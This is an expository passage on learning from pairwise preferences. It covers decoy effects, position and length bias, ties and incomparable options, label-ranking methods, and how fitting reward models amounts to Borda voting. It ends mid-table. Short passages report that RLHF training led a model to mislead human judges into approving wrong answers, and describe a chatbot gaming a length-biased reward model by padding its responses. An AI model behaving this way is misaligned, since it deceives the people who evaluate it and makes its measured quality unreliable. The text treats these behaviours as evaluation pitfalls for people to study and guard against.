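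The attraction effect does break regularity. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two figures. In one set, the first beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the second cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers then added a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy is plainly worse than the first beer (the target), but not plainly worse than the second (the competitor), which costs more.

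The decoys got only about 2% of choices, but on average a decoy raised its target's share by 9.2 percentage points, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. One car's share rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. Regularity failed in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, with the targets' share falling from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers.

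One possible explanation for the decoy effect is that a decoy with a very low quality rating could make the gap between ratings of 50 and 70 look smaller. However, decoys that stretched the range further worked no better than moderate ones. Another possibility is that people compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins, which would favor the target because it reliably beats the decoy, while the competitor may not.

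RPC's vote works the same way. Suppose the competitor beats the target 55% of the time and the decoy 60% of the time, and the target always beats the decoy. With only two options, the competitor comes first. With the decoy included, the Borda scores are 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 for the target and 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15 for the competitor, so the target comes first. Adding a bad option to the list of labels can therefore make RPC produce an attraction effect even when the judge has none.

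### How widely the attraction effect replicates

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the attraction effect depends on describing products with numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise directly judge at least one quality of the options, and found no attraction effect in any. When they added a watered-down grape drink to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop could be due to chance.

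| Choice | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles, first study | Chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| | Chance as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Chance as a number | 21% | 37% |
| | Chance as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

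In both gamble studies, the two forms of presentation gave almost the same result when the decoy was present. Without it, replacing a number with a wheel raised the riskier gamble's share by 10 points in one study and 13 in the other, about as much as adding the decoy did. So the way an experimenter presents two options can affect which one people choose, even when there is no third option.

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which gave reliable results. The effect was much smaller with pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions. Other researchers have found it with bar charts and in judgements of rectangle size, but *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes results for such visual tasks as inconsistent and sometimes reversed.

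The largest recent experiment, reported in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a robust attraction effect in 2,293 people who chose among six kinds of consumer goods. A journal accepted the design before the researchers collected any data, which prevented them from choosing an analysis to suit the results. The strength of the effect depended on the order of the options on the screen and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. But a bar chart of a laptop's speed still gives a precise measurement, so the experiment doesn't refute the claim that the effect disappears when people taste a drink or look at a photo.

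Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. *Where are the context effects?* combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that all three effects reliably change how popular one option is relative to another, which contradicts Luce's axiom. Violating regularity requires the target's absolute share to rise, which is harder to produce. Heath and Chatterjee's meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found such a rise only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand.

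Outside the laboratory, the effect appears to be small. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They chose 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on a wine app. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale, customers' preference shifted towards it by roughly 1%. The shift was much weaker among people who bought wine often.

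Devine and colleagues had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. A decoy so poor that nobody bought it would be missing from their data. The wines also weren't assigned to shops at random. The result is still a better guide to the size of the decoy effect in a real shop than a choice between two beers with quality ratings of 50 and 70. Decoys probably don't have much effect on someone who tastes wines or reads two essays. The similarity effect is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that people's tastes differ and that some options resemble each other.

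### From pairs to a full list

The theorem about RPC and the Spearman distance assumes that the judge's answers about pairs come from the same distribution of rankings as the full ranking that the program must predict. If she ranks wines differently when she sees all of them, even perfect classifiers estimate the wrong probabilities for the full ranking, because they predict how she would compare two wines when she sees only those two.

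How much the effect of the other options matters depends on the task. In label ranking, the list of options is fixed, so a restaurant can avoid the problem by asking customers to rank all its wines and splitting those rankings into pairs. In object ranking, there is no fixed list, and a program may train on pairs but then have to order a dozen bottles.

One solution is to let an alternative's utility depend on the rest of the set. Pfannschmidt and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, which they called "first evaluate then aggregate" (FETA) and "first aggregate then evaluate" (FATE). FETA calculates

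U(x) = U₀(x) + the average of U₁(x, y) over all the other options y,

where U₀(x) is the ordinary score of x and U₁(x, y) measures how much the presence of y helps x. Suppose all the ordinary scores are zero. The Malbec gets 0.7 from the presence of the Chardonnay, 0.5 from the Sauvignon and 0.1 from the Biferno. The Chardonnay gets 0.2 from the Malbec, 0.8 from the Sauvignon and 0.9 from the Biferno. If the third wine is the Sauvignon, the Malbec scores 0.6 and the Chardonnay 0.5. If it is the Biferno, the Malbec scores 0.4 and the Chardonnay 0.55, so their order reverses.

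FATE instead turns each option into a list of numbers, averages these lists to get a summary of the whole set, and scores each option against the summary. This is faster for large sets because FATE calculates the summary only once, whereas FETA evaluates every pair of options.

Both methods work well on problems designed to depend on context. One such problem was to rank five random points by their distance from the most central of the five. FATE ordered 90% of pairs correctly and FETA 76%, compared with 68% for the best method that scored each point separately. The advantage was much smaller on real data. In ranking the parts of a photograph by distance from the camera, FATE ordered 81.4% of pairs correctly and the best conventional method 80.6%.

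Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, extended both methods to choosing a subset of the options and tested them on hotel searches and document retrieval, among other problems. The new methods again performed better, but conventional ones came fairly close, and the researchers concluded that these real data sets contain only limited context-dependence. That fits the small effect in the wine purchases. It is also a reason to check for context effects before adopting a more complicated model. The check requires choices from sets of three or more options, because isolated pairs provide no data on how a third option would affect a choice.

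### Left or right, first or second

Even with only two options, one has to be on the left or come first. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. In *Order in Choice* (2009), Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues gave people several samples of a single wine and told them the wines were different. The tasters tended to prefer the first. Since people favoured the last position in one experiment and the first in the other, a developer can't assume which position has the advantage and correct for it.

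The effect of a decoy also depends on its position. Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier reanalysis of choices between shapes in a row. Decoys generally made people more likely to choose the target when they were next to it, but the effect reversed when the competitor was between the target and the decoy.

For pairs, randomising the display removes the bias. Suppose the judge prefers the Malbec to the Chardonnay 40% of the time, but in one comparison out of five she just takes the glass on the left. If the Malbec is always on the left, it wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of comparisons, and the program learns the wrong order. If a coin flip decides the sides, it wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 42%, and the order is right. The habit now adds only random error, which leaves the Malbec 8 points below 50% instead of 10, so the program needs about 1.6 times as many answers to detect the difference equally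 well.

Swapping the sides also improves a test of repeatability. A judge who always takes the left glass will appear consistent if the layout stays the same, but will reverse their answer whenever the glasses change places.

### Length and style

Randomising the sides doesn't help with length, because a long response is long on either side of the screen. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by the team behind the public voting site Chatbot Arena, estimated the effect of style on people's votes between chatbots. The team added terms for differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, which for length alone gives

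log-odds of a ≻ b = s(a) − s(b) + γ × (difference in length).

Length had by far the largest effect of the features considered, ahead of headings, lists and bold type. Some chatbots changed places in the ranking after the adjustment.

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. If better chatbots write more because they answer more fully, γ includes some of the effect of their quality, and the adjustment wrongly lowers their scores. The adjustment is justified if they write more because they pad their responses. We can't tell which is the case from the votes alone, and the same problem arises with the longer legal responses in *JudgmentBench*.

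An experiment can test the effect of length by changing a response's length and keeping its content the same. If judges prefer a response to a shorter version that makes all the same points, they prefer it because of the extra words. Someone still has to decide whether those words made the response clearer or just longer.

### Clicks on search results

The order of search results also affects the comparisons that Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier suggest inferring from clicks. Users favour results near the top, so much of the error is systematic, although Hüllermeier and Słowiński call such preferences "noisy".

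For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they used a search engine. People looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, people still tended to click on whichever came first, so they seemed to trust the search engine's order as well as their own reading. When the researchers reversed the whole first page of results, clicks moved further down the list, so the content mattered too.

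Position also affects which results people see. Suppose everyone sees the first result and 30% see the fifth. If a mediocre page in first place appeals to 20% of those who see it, and a good page in fifth place appeals to 50%, then 20% of users click the mediocre page and only 15% click the good one. Judged by clicks, the worse page looks better, and more traffic makes that wrong conclusion look more certain.

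Joachims and colleagues suggested treating a click only as evidence that the user prefers the clicked result to the unclicked ones above it, which the user has probably seen and skipped. These comparisons agreed with people's explicit judgements roughly four times out of five. However, each favours a lower result over a higher one, so a program that learns only from them could satisfy them all by reversing the current ranking.

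Randomising the order removes the effect of position here, as it does for glasses of wine. If the search engine swaps the two pages in half of the searches, each is seen by 65% of users on average, and the click rates become 13% for the mediocre page and 32.5% for the good one. However, some users are shown a worse list. Randomising also doesn't remove the effect of a misleading title, which stays with its page in either position, just as length stays with a response.

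### Consistent answers about the wrong quality

A judge who is asked which of two young wines will age better, but always picks the sweeter one, can pass every test described so far. Her answers are repeatable and transitive, they don't depend on the other wines or on which glass is on the left, and Bradley–Terry or RPC can learn them easily.

Her comparisons alone can't reveal the mistake, so someone would have to open the bottles ten years later. If the question is only which wine she enjoys, there may be no independent answer to check hers against. But many of the questions developers ask about chatbots do have one, such as whether a statement is true or a program works.

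Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024) that people noticed fewer factual errors in responses written more assertively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of training that rewards a model for convincing people. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether single answers were correct. After the training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming tasks, though the model had not become better at the tasks.

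A judge who uses the wrong criterion can look accurate until a program starts to exploit it. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of the training pairs. A judge who always picks the longer one is right 80% of the time, more than most judges in this field, and a reward model will learn her rule almost perfectly. A chatbot trained to score well on that reward model can then raise its score just by writing more. Length no longer indicates quality in the chatbot's responses, so the judge's 80% accuracy no longer applies to them. A developer could catch this beforehand by including pairs in which the longer response is known to be wrong, because the judge would choose incorrectly on all of them.

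## Pairs with no clear order: ties and incomparable options

If a judge has to pick one wine from every pair, she names a winner even when she has no clear preference. When she picks the Malbec over the Chardonnay, she could be in any of four states:

- She slightly prefers the Malbec.
- She is indifferent, meaning that she likes the two wines equally.
- She finds them incomparable. She knows both well, but one is rich and the other fresh, and she can't say that either is better or that they are equally good.
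- She has no opinion, like the people whose ratings of small talk Ghafouri and colleagues classed as non-attitudes.

If a person doesn't have even a slight preference between two wines, she may pick each about half the time, whether she finds them equally good or can't compare them. Repeating the question therefore doesn't reveal which is the case.

### The small-improvement test

We can tell indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose a judge can't choose between a Malbec and a Chardonnay at the same price, and the restaurant then takes 20p off the Malbec. If she liked the two equally, she should now choose the Malbec, so if she still can't choose, they weren't equally good to her.

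The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a well-known example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but even a slightly more successful legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one. Economists and philosophers had discussed similar arguments about preferences since the 1950s.

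Call the Malbec a, the discounted Malbec a⁺ and the Chardonnay b. The argument that the judge's preferences are incomplete then has five steps:

1. She prefers neither a to b nor b to a.
2. She prefers a⁺ to a.
3. She doesn't prefer a⁺ to b.
4. If she were indifferent between a and b, she would prefer a⁺ to b, because she prefers it to something she likes exactly as much as b.
5. This contradicts step 3, so she isn't indifferent between a and b. Her preferences leave that pair unordered.

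Step 4 assumes a form of transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) proved that the argument is valid exactly when this form of transitivity holds for the three options. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh points out that someone who is sure that preferences are complete can accept the first three steps and conclude instead that transitivity fails. It can fail when people, like the employer in Tversky's example, ignore small differences. They can be indifferent between a and b and between b and a⁺ but still prefer a⁺ to a.

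Another reply is that the judge is only uncertain. Perhaps she would enjoy the Chardonnay 50p more than the Malbec but doesn't know it yet. If so, she does have an order for the two wines, and the first step is wrong because her ignorance isn't the absence of a preference. The philosopher John Broome and others instead explain such cases by vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting a borderline man's hairs more carefully doesn't settle whether he is bald. Ruth Chang, who gave the argument its name, accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, but argues that they are still comparable. She says they are "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

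Incomplete preferences needn't prevent a sensible choice, as van Hees and colleagues also argue. If all three options are on the menu and the judge prefers neither a⁺ nor b to the other, she can sensibly order either of them, but not the full-price Malbec.

### What forced choice does to the scores

If a judge is indifferent between a Malbec and a Chardonnay but has to choose, she may as well choose at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her answers correctly gives the two wines equal scores. It also correctly predicts that she will prefer a discounted Malbec to the Chardonnay about as often as she prefers it to the full-price Malbec.

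A judge who finds the wines incomparable may also flip a coin, and the model again gives them equal scores. Suppose she chooses the discounted Malbec over the full-price one 90% of the time, chooses the full-price one by mistake the other 10%, and flips a coin whenever the Chardonnay is one of the options.

| Comparison | Her choices | Bradley–Terry, fitted to the first two pairs | Bradley–Terry, fitted to all three pairs equally |
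| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted Malbec over full-price Malbec | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Full-price Malbec over Chardonnay | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Discounted Malbec over Chardonnay | 50% | 90% | 64% |

If nobody has asked her to choose between the Chardonnay and the Malbec at 20p off, the model predicts that she will pick the Malbec 90% of the time, when she will really pick it 50% of the time. Asking her about this pair reduces that error but makes the predictions for the other two pairs wrong, because no set of scores fits all three percentages.

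RPC can store the correct probability for each pair, but its vote loses this information. The Borda scores are 1.4 for the discounted Malbec, 1.0 for the Chardonnay and 0.6 for the full-price Malbec. The vote therefore ranks the Chardonnay below the discounted Malbec and above the full-price one, although she has no preference between the Chardonnay and either Malbec.

An uncertain judge can produce almost the same answers. Suppose, as in Thurstone's model, that her impression of each wine's taste varies, with a standard deviation of 1. On average she likes the two wines equally, and a 20p discount is worth 0.1 to her on the same scale. When she compares the Malbec at two prices, she nearly always takes the cheaper one because the taste is the same. But she chooses the discounted Malbec over the Chardonnay only 53% of the time, because the discount is small compared with the variation in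 her impressions.

Her choices alone therefore can't show whether she is uncertain or finds the wines incomparable, but more tasting might. If she is uncertain, and she tasted each wine 100 times and went by her average impression, she would choose the discounted Malbec over the Chardonnay 76% of the time. A judge who finds the wines incomparable might still be unable to choose after that much tasting.

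### Letting the program abstain

Hüllermeier and colleagues ended their 2008 article by suggesting that label ranking could also allow indifference and partial orders. They considered learned preference relations "definitely more suitable" for this than utility functions, which can't leave a pair unordered.

Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010) introduced the first method two years later in *Predicting Partial Orders*. Their program abstains from ordering a pair when its prediction is too uncertain. They trained ten rankers on random resamples of the training data and used the share that ranked a ahead of b as the degree of preference for a over b. The program keeps only the preferences that reach a threshold, which it sets as low as it can without letting them form a cycle. It then adds any preferences that follow by transitivity.

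A program that abstains on every pair makes no mistakes, so they used two measures. Completeness is the share of pairs that the program orders. Correctness is the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the number it orders. If it orders five of the six pairs among four wines and gets four right, its completeness is 83% and its correctness is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. For a complete ranking, correctness equals Kendall's coefficient.

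The table gives some of their results. In the label-ranking tests, the rankers used RPC.

| Data set | Task | Correctness without abstention | Correctness with abstention | Completeness with abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iris | label ranking | .885 | .910 | 99.1% |
| vowel | label ranking | .647 | .657 | 98.8% |
| authorship | label ranking | .910 | .941 | 98.9% |
| horse colic | instance ranking | .697 | .734 | 79.0% |
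| sonar | instance ranking | .575 | .684 | 57.5% |
| breast | instance ranking | .318 | .330 | 57.8% |

Abstention helped a lot on the sonar data, but on the breast data the program left out 42% of the pairs for almost no gain. On iris and authorship, abstention can't explain the whole improvement. Even if every omitted pair would have been wrong, omitting them could raise correctness by at most twice the loss in completeness. On iris that limit is .018, but the actual gain was .025. Combining ten rankers probably accounts for the rest.

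Raising the threshold makes the program order fewer pairs, but the orderings it does give should be more reliable. The experiments generally showed this pattern.

Two years later, in *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the repairs. Their program predicts a ≻ b only if p(a≻b) is above a threshold q of at least one half. Suppose p(a≻b) = 0.8, p(b≻c) = 0.7 and p(a≻c) = 0.6. With q = 0.65, the program predicts a ≻ b and b ≻ c but abstains from ordering a and c, so its prediction isn't transitive and therefore isn't a partial order.

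To rule this out at every threshold, the probabilities must essentially satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Then, if a ≻ b and b ≻ c both pass a threshold, a ≻ c passes it too. The Plackett–Luce model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so applying a threshold to its probabilities always gives a partial order.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 customers' rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The 2010 method couldn't order more than about 40% of the pairs without producing cycles. The new method could order any share of the pairs, and it was often more correct when both methods ordered the same share.

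However, the Plackett–Luce model can't produce every partial order. Four labels allow 16 patterns of partial order, ignoring which label is which, and the model can produce 14. One of the two missing patterns comes from a judge who can rank two reds and rank two whites but can't compare a red with a white. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and the Malbec beats the Biferno and the Chardonnay beats the Sauvignon by more than that. The model makes the odds of Malbec over Sauvignon multiplied by the odds of Chardonnay over Biferno equal the product of the first two odds, which is more than 9. At least one of these red–white odds must therefore be above 3, so the program orders a red and a white.

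In the other missing pattern, three labels are ranked and a fourth is incomparable with all of them, as with a Malbec at three different prices and a Chardonnay. Separate classifiers like RPC's can represent both patterns, but their outputs may form cycles.

Abstaining is also different from predicting that the judge finds two options incomparable. The 2010 method assumes that she has a complete ranking and that the program has learned only part of it. Cheng and colleagues noted that if her true preferences are a partial order, a program should also be penalized for ordering a pair that she leaves unordered, and that this would require different learning algorithms. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the program has too little data or that she picks each option half the time. More data would help only in the first case.

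### Outranking methods

Some methods in multiple criteria decision aiding are designed to allow incomparable options. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe outranking methods, in which option a outranks option b if a is at least as good as b. The decision maker is indifferent between them if each outranks the other, and they are incomparable if neither does.

Suppose a restaurant buyer scores wines out of 10 for taste and value. In a simplified outranking method, a one-point difference doesn't count, and a wine can't outrank another that beats it by four points or more on either criterion.

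| Wines (taste, value) | Weighted sum, equal weights | Outranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (7, 6) and B (6, 7) | 6.5 each, so equal | Each outranks the other, so she is indifferent |
| C (9, 3) and D (4, 8) | 6 each, so equal | Neither outranks the other, so they are incomparable |

Both pairs tie under the weighted sum, but outranking distinguishes two similar wines from two that are good in very different ways. If C's value score were raised to 4, the weighted sum would rank C above D, but outranking would still leave them incomparable.

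The buyer has to supply the thresholds, either directly or through examples. Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that people find it hard to state them directly. Incomparable options make it harder to give a clear recommendation, so analysts in this field try to reduce their number by learning more about what the decision maker wants.

### When judges can answer "tie"

People differ in how often they use a tie option. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the 15 experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, which the researchers took as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But an expert who finds the paintings harder to compare might also declare more ties and agree less with the others.

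*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena. For pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes for one or the other, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for pairs where those votes were almost evenly divided. We would expect this if voters use "tie" for responses they find equally good. Incomparable responses could produce the same pattern, because forced choices between them would also be about evenly divided.

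Developers can drop ties or count each one as half a win for each side. Suppose a judge prefers *a* in 8% of comparisons, prefers *b* in 2% and declares a tie in 90%. Option *a* wins 80% of the time if developers drop the ties, but 53% if they count them as half-wins, which shrinks the Bradley–Terry gap from 1.39 to 0.12. In the Chatbot Arena data, including ties likewise reduced the smallest margins between chatbots. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* concludes that dropping ties overstates how easily human votes can separate two systems.

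Another solution is to model ties directly. Zhao and colleagues used the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry with a parameter ν for how readily judges declare ties:

p(tie) = ν·exp((s(a) + s(b))/2) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b)) + ν·exp((s(a) + s(b))/2)).

With the tie parameter ν set to 0.5, judges declare a tie 20% of the time when the scores are equal, 14% when they are 2 apart and 6% when they are 4 apart. A single ν gives all pairs with the same score gap the same tie rate. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) relaxes this by giving each pair its own tie parameter. In both versions, a "tie" could mean that the judge is indifferent or that they find the options incomparable. Distinguishing the two would require a separate "can't compare" button or a small-improvement test.

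Some ties hide a slight preference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested this with a language model as the judge, using 3,662 pairs of responses that the model had scored equally although the reference answers favoured one. When the model had to compare the two responses directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Many of the ties arose because its scores were coarse. People who score on a five-point scale may have the same problem, but this experiment didn't test them.

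Keeping ties seems to do limited harm if a tie means that the two options are close. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulated decision makers who declared a tie whenever two options' true utilities were nearly equal. At the highest tie threshold tested, one of the methods lost about a fifth of its score on one measure of ranking accuracy, falling from 0.418 to 0.335. The simulated decision makers had a utility for every option, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when some options are incomparable.

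In other ties, each option is better in a different respect, which is closer to incomparability. *EditReward* (2025), which trained a reward model for edited images, found that this was often true of overall ties. Its training data therefore include each such pair twice, once with each image as the winner. This made training steadier and improved results on validation data more consistently. But if a model gives each image only one overall score, the two opposite labels favour equal scores, as two half-wins do, and the information about the images' different strengths is lost.

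A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. *R²LR* (2026), another study of image editing, reports two kinds of accuracy. One leaves out the pairs that people rated as equal. The other includes them and counts the model as correct on a tie only if its two scores differ by less than a set threshold. Suppose people rate 20 of 100 pairs as equal, and a model orders the other 80 correctly but always gives scores that differ by more than the threshold. Its accuracy is 100% by the first measure and 80% by the second.

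## Several judges and one ranking

Most reward models learn from the pooled answers of many judges. RPC can do so without any change, because its mathematics never uses the judge's identity.

The theorem about the Spearman distance assumes that each case has a probability distribution over rankings. With one judge, the distribution describes how her ranking varies between occasions. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that it can also describe a group of voters. In the Borda count, a voting rule, each voter's first choice out of m alternatives gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. If the probability of each ranking is the share of voters who hold it, ordering the alternatives by total points gives the same ranking as RPC.

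Suppose six of ten guests rank three wines a ≻ b ≻ c and the other four rank them b ≻ c ≻ a. Wine a gets 12 points, b gets 14 and c gets 4. The points per guest equal the Borda scores of the judge described earlier, who held the first ranking 60% of the time and the second 40%. RPC therefore predicts b ≻ a ≻ c in both cases.

This ranking predicts what the single judge will want next time, but for the ten guests it is a compromise between people who disagree. A restaurant that knows which wine each guest prefers could do better by pouring a for six of them and b for the other four. Knowing who the single judge is wouldn't help, because she wants different wines on different evenings.

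### What 60 to 40 leaves out

Suppose 60 of 100 guests slightly prefer a to b, and would enjoy it one point more. The other 40 strongly prefer b, and would enjoy it five points more. If the restaurant can pour only one wine, choosing a over b gains 60 points of enjoyment and loses 200. If the 40 preferred b by only one point, choosing a would gain 60 and lose 40. The comparisons are 60 to 40 either way, so they can't show which wine would give more enjoyment in total. (This assumes that one guest's points are worth the same as another's, which is itself debatable.)

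Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the program's data, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the judge had in mind. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained on its users' comparisons, it mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but does the poorer students great harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank the options correctly by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

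For each pair of items a and b, pooled comparisons estimate the probability that a randomly chosen judge, on a random occasion, picks a over b. Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predictions are closest to these probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

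Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when judges are anonymous and have to choose, their answers reveal only the net preference, here 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points. The answers don't reveal how large the lasting differences between judges are, or how many judges had no preference and picked at random.

### Fitting scores as a kind of election

A Bradley–Terry model ranks alternatives by Borda score if judges compare every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this still holds when the judges have different, unrecorded preferences. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each alternative. The judges' answers needn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so fitting the model is in effect an election under Borda's rules, whether or not the developers intended one.

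The winner can differ from the alternative with the highest average utility. In their example, judges fall into three groups with the following utilities.

| Alternative | 60% of judges | 30% of judges | 10% of judges | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A majority prefers a to b and a to c, and a has by far the highest average. But the Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a and 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for b, so the model ranks b first. The 90% who prefer b to c do so by only one point, but the Borda score counts each of those preferences as much as a ten-point preference.

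The two orders agree if each judge's utility for an alternative is the alternative's average utility plus independent noise, with the same noise distribution for every alternative. This assumption is plausible when judges make similar errors about every alternative. It fails when some alternatives divide people and others don't, as in the table.

Borda's rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If three of the six guests who prefer wine a falsely rank b last (a ≻ c ≻ b), b drops from 14 points to 11 and a wins with 12.

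Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in a public data set of chatbot comparisons. In half of it, judges chose the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one in 52.4% of cases. The figure was 3.7% with only the harmlessness data and 25.1% with both.

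One proposal is to learn a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version uses Thurstone's formula with a separate standard deviation for each reply, and another spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. With the second version, judging each reply by the bottom of its range cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making the model less accurate about helpfulness. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that judgements of a reply conflict, but they can't tell from it whether the conflict is between people, criteria or one person's moods.

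### What later work added

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind the Borda result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Later research has extended the result and shown where it does not hold. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

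One condition of the theorem is that the program can set every score freely. Real reward models never quite meet it, because they calculate scores from shared features. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the same weights have to fit all the comparisons at once. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the best overall fit can then put b ahead of a although every judge prefers a.

Other researchers have asked how bad the Borda winner can be. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula with precision β. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that the best alternative's average utility is at most

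((β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)))²

times that of the Borda winner. At β = 2, the bound is 1.7, so the Borda winner has at least 58% of the best possible average. At β = 10, the bound is 25, which guarantees only 4%. Greater precision weakens the guarantee because a precise judge nearly always picks the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot. A noisier judge picks it more often when the gap is large, so the percentages contain some information about strength.

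For very precise judges, the Nash mixture of responses has a worst-case ratio of about β/2. Halpern and colleagues report that no method can do better in the worst case if each judge makes only one comparison.

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known proof in 1951. In its usual modern form, his theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into one group ranking, possibly with ties. With at least two voters, no such rule can meet all three of these conditions: the group prefers a to b whenever everyone does; the group's order of a and b depends only on how each person orders those two; and no single person's preferences always decide the result. The Borda count violates the second condition. If the ten guests are offered only wines a and b, a wins by six votes to four. Adding c puts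 b first, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

In language-model data, the extra option is often a near-copy of an existing one. If c is the same answer as b with slightly clumsier wording, it is a decoy that gives b easy wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives a response less weight if many others resemble it. The remedy's guarantee requires preference probabilities to change gradually as the wording changes, so that judges divide almost evenly between near-copies. It wouldn't cover the ten guests, because they all notice the difference between b and c.

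Some developers replace the answers about each pair with the majority's answer before training. With complete data, a Bradley–Terry model then ranks alternatives by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. For the ten guests, this ranks alternative a first. A routine step in preparing the data can therefore change both the voting rule and the winner.

### How much judges disagree

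MultiPref is a data set of 10,461 comparisons between the responses of six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used it to test whether the choice of judges affects the results. The two experts gave different answers in 50.1% of comparisons, and these comparisons had no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule.

Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. He ran the same analysis on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts had judged some of the same pairs.

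| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
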